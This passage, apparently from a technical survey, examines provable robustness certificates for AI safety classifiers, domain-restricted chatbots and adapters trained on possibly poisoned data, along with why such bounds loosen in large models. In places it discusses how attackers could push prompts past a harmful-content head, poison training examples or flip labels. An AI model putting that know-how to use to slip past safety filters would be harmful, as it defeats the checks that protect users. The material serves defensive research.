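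Kezins and colleagues attribute the low share to Llama spreading harmful examples over a wide region, but the number of dimensions may account for much of it. A new vector is inside the box only if it falls within the observed range along every axis. If it comes from the same distribution as the 9,900 others, it has about a 0.02% chance of falling outside that range on any one axis. With 4,096 independent axes, it has only a 44% chance of being inside the box. With 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the chance is 86%, close to the 83% they measured. This comparison is rough because real axes are not fully independent, but it suggests that boxes fitted this way need far more examples as models get wider.

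### Coverage of a fitted distribution

Kezins and colleagues also model the harmful vectors as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. The head's linear part, z = w·x + b, maps each Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ to a normal distribution with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so the share above the threshold has an exact formula. For example, a threshold of 0.8 corresponds to z = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If z has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, 79% of the distribution lies above that value.

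The next table sets this coverage beside the classifiers' results on real test examples:

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful examples flagged, out of 100 | Harmless examples flagged, out of 100 | Coverage of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

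BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold where it flags most harmless text. Its 55% coverage at the higher threshold is also hard to interpret, because BERT flagged 86 of the 100 real harmful examples at that threshold. The mixture for BERT has only one Gaussian, which can match the average and spread of the scores but not the shape of their distribution. The Llama mixture ignores correlations between coordinates, so even the spread may be wrong.

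The coverage figures are therefore exact for a fitted distribution, which may differ from the distribution of harmful prompts. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier flags would give a more direct estimate. Neither figure bounds how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker can search for prompts that ordinary users rarely write.

### Does a counterexample correspond to any text?

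There may be no prompt that produces the hidden vector at the worst corner of a box. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their vectors are isolated points in a continuous space. Similarly, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its hidden vectors directly, almost surely creates vectors that no prompt can produce.

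But an attacker doesn't need to hit the corner exactly. In the two-dimensional example, the sum at (1, 3) is 1 below the threshold and w has length √5, so the head also misses every vector within 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 of that corner. The practical risk depends on whether a harmful prompt lands that close. The steering paper leaves to future work the corresponding question of how close steered vectors come to those of natural prompts.

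In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in models such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely lead to different final vectors, so a final vector that a prompt produces identifies that prompt in principle. For such vectors, Kezins and colleagues' claim that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into a prompt is too strong. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the exact text by trying vocabulary tokens one position at a time, but it needs the hidden vectors at every position. They leave an efficient method that uses only the final vector to future work.

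### The composition problem

Even a head that passes the test protects the whole classifier only under a further condition. Let X be the set of inputs that the developer wants to cover, Φ the transformer that turns them into hidden vectors, and R the region in which the head is certified. The certificate covers X only if

Φ(x) lies in R for every x in X

Proving this requires bounds through every layer of Φ, including the frozen weights and any adapter. Suppose the head is safe within a distance of 0.5 around a prompt's hidden vector, and an attacker can move the embedded input by 0.01. If Φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 9.8, the hidden vector moves by at most 0.098 and the certificate holds. If the best available bound is 16,800, as for the earlier stack of 24 blocks, it allows the hidden vector to move by up to 168, so the exact result for the head cannot be used even if the true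 movement is tiny.

The Llama classifier is even harder to certify because its dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Its LoRA updates lie inside Φ, so the head certificate does not bound them. Retraining the adapter can move every hidden vector without changing the region in which the head is safe. Certificates for single attention heads have the same limitation.

If X is a short list of prompts, the developer can compute Φ(x) for each one, much as erase-and-check does with its shortened prompts. But then the developer can also compute the classifier's final scores, and doesn't need a certified region. Regions help only when X is too large to check prompt by prompt, which is also when Φ is difficult to bound.

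### Monotone layers

Restricting the weights can make a larger component easy to certify. A feed-forward network with no negative weights and a non-decreasing activation function is monotone, meaning that raising any input never lowers any output. If each input can vary independently within a fixed interval, every output is lowest when all the inputs are at their minimum and highest when all are at their maximum. Running the network at these two extremes gives the exact range of every output, however many layers the network has.

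IBP is exact for these networks too, because taking the absolute values of their weights changes nothing. For example, the small adapter x + ReLU(x) has a true range of [−1, 2] for x between −1 and 1, and IBP computes the same range. But an adapter without negative weights can't subtract part of its input, as x − ReLU(x) does, so it can't represent some functions that an ordinary adapter could learn.

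Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, used monotone networks in T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced each feed-forward layer with

h + A⁺g(Ah)

The fixed matrix A measures the hidden vector h along chosen directions of meaning, g is a monotone network, and A⁺ maps the result back. If one hidden vector measures at least as high as another in all these directions, it is guaranteed to do so after the layer.

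This holds for one layer at a time. Cooper and colleagues leave attention unrestricted to let it express negation and contradiction, so it can reverse the order again. A stronger safety instruction in the prompt may therefore still weaken the model's caution. The researchers say their work gives no formal robustness certificates.

The test task was summarising news articles, and the attack was HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose up to five tokens to replace. An attack counted as successful if it raised the model's loss by more than 10%. It succeeded on 19% of 100 articles with the monotone layers, 63% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% with the original model. Summary quality fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

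Cooper and colleagues suggest that some units in the monotone networks saturate, so their output hardly changes and the gradients weaken. If so, HotFlip could miss damaging replacements, and the networks may be less robust than they appear. A search that doesn't use gradients would help to settle this. Their other attack, a fixed trigger phrase in front of every article, raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so it provides little evidence.

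### Bounding the answer instead of the hidden vector

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid the composition problem by filtering the model's answers. They consider a chatbot that should answer only questions about one subject, and limit the probability that any prompt can make it give a particular off-topic answer. Their method, VALID, adds a small language model G, trained only on the permitted subject, to the main model L:

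1. L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y|x), the probability that L gives to this answer, and G(y), the probability that G gives to it. G never sees the prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), the system returns the answer. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times in total, and then refuses.

The threshold k sets how strict the filter is. For every prompt x, the probability that the complete system M gives the answer y satisfies

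M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

An answer y can pass the filter only if L produces it with probability at most 2^(kN)·G(y). The system makes at most T attempts, so it returns y with probability at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). This bound does not contain the prompt x, so no choice of prompt can raise it.

Suppose k = 2, T = 1 and an off-topic answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.05 under G. The bound is (4 × 0.05)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If an attacker's prompt makes L give each token a probability of 0.9, the filter rejects the answer, because L's probability is 18 times G's for each token and the filter allows only four times. To pass the filter, the attacker would have to lower L's probability to 0.2 per token, and L would then almost never generate the answer. For an on-topic answer with a probability of 0.5 per token under G, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

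In two of the three main experiments, L was Gemma-2-2B with a LoRA adapter, trained on Shakespeare's plays or on computer science news. The bound does not contain L's weights, so it stays valid if the developer retrains the adapter, although the system may then refuse more or fewer answers.

### The price in refused answers

For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as L and a model with 184 million parameters as G. They computed the bound for each of a set of off-topic answers from a general question-answering dataset. When they set k so that the largest of these bounds was 10⁻⁵, the filter wrongly rejected 15% of the medical answers in a single attempt. In a separate test, allowing five attempts roughly halved the wrong refusals for most thresholds and multiplied the bound by only five.

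On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research, Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% without the filter. The score fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. A question counts as correct if L chooses the right option and the filter accepts the reference answer, so the scores do not cover answers that L writes itself.

The filter did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The score was 37.1% with a bound of 1, which excludes nothing, and 14.1% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. G was trained on PubMedQA, and many MMLU answers were unlike its training data. The certificate is still valid, but the system refuses too often to be useful.

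G does not receive the prompt as input, so it cannot detect whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when a user asks how often to shower. G also captures little of a text's meaning, so it may accept false or dangerous medical advice that sounds medical.

### One answer or all off-topic answers

The bound applies to each off-topic answer separately. If 100,000 different off-topic answers each have a bound of 10⁻⁵, the bounds still allow the chatbot to go off topic every time. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic answer per year. In that system, each off-topic answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average, so a thousand of them could together appear about 300 times a year.

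Adding up the bounds for a finite list of answers is easy, and most are far below the largest. With k set to refuse 10% of on-topic answers, 95% of the off-topic test answers had bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. But nobody can list every off-topic answer. For ten-token answers with k = 2 and one attempt, the sum of all the bounds is 2²⁰, or about a million, times the probability that G itself writes an off-topic answer of that length. To keep the total below 1%, G would have to write such an answer less than once in 100 million answers. For 50-token answers, the factor rises from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰.

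*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) studies the total probability of a harmful output for a given prompt. There are too many possible outputs to compute this total exactly. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero, since a well-trained model rarely produces such outputs. The paper's method steers the sampling towards harmful outputs, which raises the lower bound while keeping it valid. This can prove that a model is at least somewhat unsafe on a particular prompt, whereas domain certification limits how often a particular answer can appear, whatever the prompt.

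## Certificates for the adapter's weights and training data

Interval bounds can also certify an adapter against changes to its weights or training data. Each trainable weight then becomes an interval instead of a number.

### Multiplying two intervals

The smallest possible LoRA update is bax, where b, a and x are single numbers. Suppose x = 1, training has produced a = 1 and b = 0.5, and each weight may move by up to ρ. As in the IBP rule for attention, the four products of endpoints give the exact range. For whole matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, use a faster rule that costs about four ordinary matrix multiplications. With centres μ and radii r, it gives

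radius of ba = |μ_b|r_a + |μ_a|r_b + r_a r_b

| Movement ρ allowed for each weight | Exact range of ba | Exact width | Width by the faster rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.36, 0.66] | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | [−1, 3] | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | [−4.5, 7.5] | 12 | 14 |

Up to ρ = 0.5, the exact width grows in proportion to ρ. Beyond that, the interval for b contains zero and the width grows faster, so raising ρ from 1 to 2 triples it. In LoRA training B starts at zero, so any box around the starting point falls in this faster-growing range.

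The order of multiplication also matters, as Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. Merging B and A first gives the tighter bound when inputs vary and weights are fixed, but computing Ax first is better when the weights vary and the input is fixed. For example, let A = (1, −1), B = 1 and x = (1, 1), and let each weight move by 0.1. Then Ax lies within 0.2 of zero and BAx within 0.22, which is exact. Multiplying B by A first gives the intervals [0.81, 1.21] and [−1.21, −0.81], whose sum can be as far as 0.4 from zero.

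### Why a small adapter is easier to bound

If every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change by up to 0.001 and every input entry has size 1, each output can change by up to 4.1. Suppose instead that the matrix is frozen and only the entries of A and B in a rank-8 LoRA update BA can change, again by up to 0.001 each. If the entries of B have size 0.01 and those of Ax have size 1, each output can change by only up to 0.37. This advantage shrinks as the entries of B grow, and at about 0.12 the LoRA bound is as wide as the one for the full matrix.

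The position of the trainable weights matters at least as much as their number. With a fixed input, every value before the first trainable layer is a single number rather than an interval, however large the frozen model is. If the developer trains only a linear layer on top, the intervals pass through that layer alone. LoRA updates in every layer of a 24-layer transformer are harder to bound, because an interval that starts in the first layer must pass through 23 more, including their attention.

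Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that in deep networks, intervals in early layers widen the output bounds most, so a method that searches for safe intervals may leave these layers almost no room to change.

### A box of permitted updates

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues want to let developers update a model without retesting its old abilities each time. They search for a box of weights (an interval for each weight) in which a chosen property always holds, such as at least 90% accuracy on the original task. Later training can use any data and algorithm. If an update pushes a weight outside its interval, the developer moves that weight back to the nearest end.

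Suppose the input to a linear layer with two classes is an embedding of length 1 with 1,024 equal entries, each 1/32, so the entries add up to 32. If the score is 1.6 above the decision threshold, every weight can move by up to 0.05 before the answer can change. This limit is exact for one example, but different examples have different worst-case weights. The bound on accuracy can therefore count two examples as misclassified even when no single update would cause both errors.

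To find a large box, the method increases the box's size and adds a penalty when the IBP bound does not meet the required accuracy. A final check then computes the certificate. The certificate also needs a statistical correction because accuracy on a sample can differ from accuracy in general. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this correction lowers a certified accuracy of 90% to about 86%. The examples must not have been used to choose the box.

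The experiments cover all of one small network, which has two eight-channel convolutional layers and a dense layer and learned handwritten digits two at a time. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, only the classifier on top was trainable after the initial task. The language experiments trained a linear layer to recognise hate speech from the embeddings of frozen models, including OpenAI's 3-large. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report non-trivial guarantees for the original hate-speech task after updates on five other datasets. The size of the language model does not loosen these guarantees, because its embeddings never change.

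A large box can be of little use for learning a new task. The search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay nearly fixed. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary box. It rose to 73% when the search used some data from that task and froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for it. Without such data, the best result was 39%. A developer who knows roughly what later updates are for can therefore get a much more useful certificate.

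### Every adapter that poisoned training could produce

In a poisoning attack, someone alters the training data to change what the model learns. Sosnin and colleagues bound all the weights that training could then reach. Their method, abstract gradient training, starts from a single set of initial weights and keeps an interval for each weight. At every training step it does the following:

1. It bounds the gradient for each training example, over all weights in the current box and all permitted changes to the example.
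2. For each weight separately, it assumes that the attacker alters the n examples that can move the average gradient furthest.
3. It subtracts the highest possible average gradient, times the learning rate, from the weight's lower limit, and the lowest possible one from its upper limit.

After training, a prediction is safe from poisoning if every set of weights in the final box gives the same answer. The second step is sound but conservative, because it lets the attacker choose different examples for different weights.

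If attackers can replace examples arbitrarily, one example could have an enormous gradient, so the training procedure must limit each entry of a gradient to between −κ and κ. Suppose κ is 1, an attacker replaces 60 examples in a batch of 6,000, and the clean examples all have a gradient of zero for some weight. The average gradient for that weight moves by at most 0.01. With the same 60 replacements in a batch of 60,000, it would move by at most 0.001, so larger batches give tighter bounds.

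More training steps make the bounds looser, even when training shrinks the differences between possible weight values. For example, suppose a single weight θ is trained with the loss (θ − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step shrinks the distance between two starting values by a factor of 0.8, but the interval method treats θ and its gradient as independent, so it widens the interval by a factor of 1.2. After ten steps, a starting interval of width 1 has a true width of 0.11 and a computed width of 6.2. Consistent with this, Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

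*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) lists three further conditions. The initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate must all be the same with and without the attack. The paper also describes an exact formulation that avoids treating related quantities as independent, but solving it is NP-hard in general. This formulation needs a copy of every trainable weight for every training step. For one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 1,000 steps, that is 16.8 billion copies, or 65.5 million with a rank-8 LoRA update.

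### How much poisoning the bounds tolerate

Two of the 2024 experiments resemble adapter training, because Sosnin and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and trained only the dense ones. In one, they used a small network to classify retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 100 units. They pre-trained it on scans that excluded the rarest disease, then introduced batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease.

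When attackers could flip labels, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model at about 600 altered scans per batch, or 20% of those showing the new disease. When they could change each pixel by up to 0.02, it fell below that level at about 500. Beyond these points, the certificate no longer shows that the extra training helped. Changed pixels, unlike changed labels, affect the output of the frozen layers, so Sosnin and colleagues had trained those layers for robustness beforehand.

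The other experiment adapted PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles, to a video with difficult lighting. Only its dense layers, with 100, 50 and 10 units, were trainable. The error bounds worsened as the number of altered labels grew, at a rate that depended strongly on how far each label could change. When whole networks were trained to predict household electricity use, wider and deeper networks had looser bounds.

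The method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but a much simpler idea gives stronger certificates. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Flipping one label can change only one model's vote. If 2,000 models vote for the winner and 600 for the runner-up, a tie requires at least 700 flipped labels.

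In a comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels, abstract gradient training never did better than DPA, although DPA used 3,000 models. Replacing these models with 3,000 small adapters on a shared frozen model would require far less storage, but each adapter would still learn from only 20 of the 60,000 training digits.

### Few-shot adaptation with poisoned examples

A developer with only a few examples per class can adapt a model without training any weights. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, LeFCert, that does this with CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors in the same space. LeFCert stores K examples of each class instead of training an adapter, and compares a test image with those examples and with the text of the class label.

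For each class, LeFCert sorts the distances from the test image to the examples and removes the M smallest and M largest. It does the same with the distances from the examples to the label text. The score is

R = P + λQd

where P is the sum of the remaining distances to the test image, Q is the average of the remaining distances to the label text, d is the distance between test image and label text, and λ sets the weight of the text. The class with the lowest score wins. An attacker who alters examples can change P and Q but not d.

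Suppose λ = 0, M = 1 and the correct class has distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Its score is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.2. One altered example can shift the kept distances up by one place, which raises the score to at most 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.5. A rival with distances 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 has a score of 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.4, and one altered example can lower it to at least 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.1. The correct class therefore keeps the lower score and wins, however the attacker uses one altered example.

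With two altered examples in the correct class, trimming can remove only one of the two extreme distances. The largest possible distance is 2, so the score can reach 0.5 + 0.6 + 2 = 3.1, and the certificate fails. The general formulas for these bounds shift the kept distances in the same way. The paper's theorem sorts the distances from largest to smallest, but its formulas are correct only when they are sorted from smallest to largest.

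LeFCert-LD, a variant for a weaker attacker, averages each image's embedding over noisy copies after a diffusion model has removed the noise. The table gives certified accuracy with five classes and ten examples per class:

| Images and method | No altered examples | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-LD | 68% | 52% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 2% |
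| Tiered-ImageNet, LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet, LeFCert-LD | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% | 28% |
| CUB birds, LeFCert | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CUB birds, LeFCert-LD | 90% | 80% | 70% | 54% | 28% | 22% |

The sudden drop to zero comes from the trimming. Lai and colleagues found that M = 4 worked best for ten examples, which leaves only two distances per class. A fifth altered example can put an extreme value into that small sum. The figures in the table come from 50 test images per dataset, but a separate test with 500 images shows the same pattern. LeFCert certified 90% on CIFAR-FS and 71% on Tiered-ImageNet with four altered examples, but none on either dataset with five.

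Much of LeFCert's success comes from the text term. Without it, LeFCert becomes an earlier method, FCert, which certified 72% on CIFAR-FS and 70% on Tiered-ImageNet with three altered examples. Lai and colleagues also certify groups of test images together, since an attacker has to use the same altered examples against all of them. This raised the Tiered-ImageNet result for four altered examples from 71% to 85%.

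LeFCert lets the attacker replace an example completely, whereas LeFCert-LD allows only an ℓ2 change of 0.1 to each altered image. LeFCert-LD averages the embedding over noise with standard deviation σ, which limits the embedding's Lipschitz constant to at most √(2/π)/σ. With σ = 1, a change of 0.1 to an image moves its embedding by at most 0.08, so even nine altered examples may leave the answer unchanged. LeFCert also covers these small changes and certifies more images than LeFCert-LD when up to three examples are altered. LeFCert-LD becomes useful when five or more are altered.

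LeFCert-LD is also far slower than LeFCert. On Tiered-ImageNet, ten rounds of five test images took about an hour with LeFCert-LD and about five seconds with LeFCert. Lai and colleagues estimate each average from 1,000 noisy copies, but their algorithm for the bounds doesn't account for the sampling error.

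## Why the bounds loosen as models grow

Certificates that bound a network's computation cover only small networks, single components, or a few trainable layers on top of a frozen model. This is because errors compound from layer to layer, the inputs have many dimensions, the frozen weights never had certified training, and the proofs need a lot of memory and time. Smoothing avoids only some of these problems.

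### Depth and width

If a bound makes the interval three times too wide at every layer, the interval is 3¹² = 531,441 times too wide after 12 layers. If the excess is 10% per layer, the interval ends up 3.1 times too wide.

Mao and colleagues calculate the excess for IBP in linear layers with random weights, which is how training usually starts. With d units between two layers, the entries of the merged matrix grow only with √d, because products of opposite sign cancel, while IBP's total grows with d. The tightness (the width of the smallest possible box divided by the width of the IBP box) is therefore about √(π/2d):

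| Units between the two layers | Tightness | Excess width of the IBP box |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 2.3 times |
| 500 | 0.056 | 18 times |
| 4,096 | 0.020 | 51 times |

A rank-8 LoRA update, BA, passes through only eight units. With random weights, a separate bound on BA would be 2.3 times too wide, while a bound on two frozen layers of width 4,096 would be 51 times too wide. Trained weights aren't random, but the comparison suggests that most of the looseness in an adapted model comes from the frozen layers.

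Mao and colleagues also prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth in linear networks. For L layers, it is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Twelve random layers of width 4,096 therefore give an IBP box at least 18 billion times too wide. Adding a ReLU between two wide layers raises tightness by a factor of only about √2, and in experiments with convolutional ReLU networks, tightness also fell as width and depth increased.

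Certified training can compensate for width more easily than for depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with IBP at radius 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, although a deeper network should fit its training data better. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising that share, but by less each time. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on test images only slightly, from 60.9% to 62.0% with IBP-R and from 62.8% to 63.3% with SABR.

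### The limit of bounding one neuron at a time

Linear bounds lose much less tightness per layer than IBP, but CROWN's are still limited because it chooses the lines for each ReLU independently of the other neurons in the layer. The tightest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph on an interval is a triangle. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that CROWN, IBP, the usual zonotopes and several other methods all produce bounds no better than the best one these triangles allow. Reformulating the problem in its dual form, as some verifiers do, does not improve on that limit.

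A small network shows what the triangles miss. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The true maximum is 2. Each ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper side of its triangle is the line (z + 2)/2. Adding the two lines gives x₁ + 2, which can reach 3. At (1, 0), for example, the triangles allow both ReLUs to output 1.5, although both actually output 1. No method that uses only the range of each ReLU's input can get below 3 here.

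Salman and colleagues measured how much this limit matters in practice. They computed the best bound the triangles allow, which required solving an optimisation problem for every neuron in every layer. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained in the ordinary way on handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, a fast approximate method certified 24% of the test images, and the best possible triangle bound certified 34%. An exact solver with a limit of one hour per problem certified 51%, so at least 17% of the images were robust but could not be certified with triangles. An attack left 80% of the images correctly classified, so no method could certify more than that.

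They also compared certified radii with the radii at which attacks succeeded. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the best certified radius for digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset because the comparison required so much computation.

One way past the limit is branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. In the example, each of the two ReLUs can have a positive or negative input, which gives four cases. Both ReLUs are linear in each case, so the bound is exactly 2. With n uncertain neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, although a good verifier can often stop long before examining them all.

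The other way is to bound each neuron using its separate inputs and not only the range of their weighted sum. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. These tighter bounds add up to 2 without any case splits. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation of single neurons and reports a fast algorithm that outperforms the best possible triangle bound. The limit therefore applies to a particular family of methods. Tighter relaxations remove some of the excess at each layer, but the rest still compounds with depth.

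### What a radius covers in many dimensions

A prompt of 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each is a vector of 2,097,152 numbers. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 1 covers every change of up to 1/√2,097,152 ≈ 0.0007 to each number. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the same radius covers changes of up to 0.018 to each number.

A tighter bound cannot always give a larger certified radius. Suppose a linear score has 2.1 million weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. Shifting every input by 0.0007 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 1, so the ℓ2 certificate for this score is exact and the corresponding ℓ∞ radius is only 0.0007. A larger radius would require a less sensitive function.

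For smoothing, a natural remedy would be to replace Gaussian noise with noise that suits ℓ∞ changes. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that this hardly helps. They consider a large class of noise distributions in which each coordinate receives its own independent noise. For p > 2, the largest ℓp radius that such smoothing can certify in d dimensions shrinks at least as fast as

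1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

Going from 3,072 to 2.1 million dimensions multiplies d by 683, which lowers the limit on the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of 26 and the limit on the ℓ4 radius by a factor of 5. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the theorem does not imply that an ℓ2 radius must shrink. Gaussian noise achieves the same dependence on d. Some alternatives are worse, such as uniform noise in a cube, for which the limit on the ℓ∞ radius falls as 1/d, or 683-fold.

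In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) reach a similar limit from a different assumption, that the certificate uses only how often the classifier gives each label under noise. In high dimensions, such a certificate cannot achieve useful certified accuracy for ℓp changes larger than about d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ changes, the radius again shrinks as 1/√d.

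Both theorems limit the robustness that smoothing can prove, not the network's actual robustness. They also leave room for certificates that use more information than the votes. The constant in the limit of Kumar, Levine and colleagues grows with the noise level, so heavier noise can recover part of the loss for large photographs that stay recognisable under it. For certificates that count changed tokens, masking hides whole tokens, so the guarantee depends on the share of tokens kept and not on the width of the embedding.

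Adapting the noise to each input or direction does not solve the problem. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites earlier work showing that these variants also suffer in high dimensions. It instead projects the input onto a smaller space before adding noise, so changes in the discarded directions have no effect. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an ℓ2 certificate for the original input. (It is unrelated to the method of the same name that chooses a noise level for each image.)

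How much a projection helps against ℓ∞ changes depends on the directions it keeps. If four inputs can each change by up to ε, a projection that keeps only the first input limits the projected change to ε. A projection that keeps the direction in which all four rise together allows a change of up to 2ε, the full Euclidean length of the original change. The matrix A in a LoRA update also projects onto a few directions, but it offers no such protection because W₀ passes on many of the directions that A discards.

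### Frozen weights

Certified training tightens bounds by changing the network's weights, but nearly all of an adapted model's weights are frozen. An adapter therefore probably cannot make bounds tight throughout a large model that was trained in the ordinary way. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is indirect.

The clearest support comes from Salman and colleagues, who trained the same small design in different ways. Both networks in the table have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1:

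| Training | Error on unaltered digits | Error under attack | Highest possible error by an exact solver | Highest possible error by the best triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked examples | 3.3% | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
| Certified | 4.1% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

The attack succeeded about equally often against both networks, but the triangle bound left 46 percentage points of uncertainty for the first and four for the second. The exact solver timed out on the first network but finished every problem on the second. Whether a network can be certified thus depends heavily on how its weights were produced, even at this size.

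The CIFAR-10 comparison by Mao and colleagues gives similar evidence, but it also weakens the inference because certification did not require high tightness. At radius 2/255, COLT, a certified training method that uses no IBP bounds, had a tightness of only 0.009, yet a more precise verifier still certified 60.7% of images. An adapter might therefore need to raise tightness only slightly, although COLT, too, could adjust every layer.

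Low-rank updates are poorly suited to tightening interval bound propagation (IBP), as a rough calculation shows. IBP is exact when no weights are negative, so one way to tighten it is to make the weights positive. Suppose a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has random entries with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. Adding 0.06 to every entry is a rank-one update, and it makes about 99.9% of the entries positive. But the update has a spectral norm of 246, compared with about 2.6 for the frozen matrix, so it would tighten the bound by overwhelming whatever the frozen layer had learned. Better updates surely exist, but a low rank leaves little freedom to find them.

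However, ordinary training does not rule out tight bounds on a single component. GPT-2 had ordinary training, yet Ataei's conic bounds on its individual attention heads were within a few percent of the worst case at small radii. The constraint also depends on the frozen model's training. If that model had certified training, a small adapter might preserve most of its robustness.

Smoothing avoids the constraint because it never bounds the weights. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) combined a diffusion denoiser with an unadapted BEiT-large, as Carlini and colleagues had done. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, they certified 55.2% of the images at ℓ2 radius 0.25 and 48.2% at 0.75.

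To test interval and linear bounds directly, one could train only an adapter on a certified loss and compare the result with that of training every layer of the same model. This would be feasible on a small vision transformer.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, gives an idea of the sizes that researchers consider challenging. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems. Each set had a total time limit of six hours, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, ran on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. The table lists some of the networks:

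| Network | Parameters | Input numbers that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators, some with a vision transformer | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values |

These are the sizes of the problems posed, whether or not the tools solved them. The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The image generators can be large because only five inputs vary, which leaves a verifier a small region to search. Some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel.

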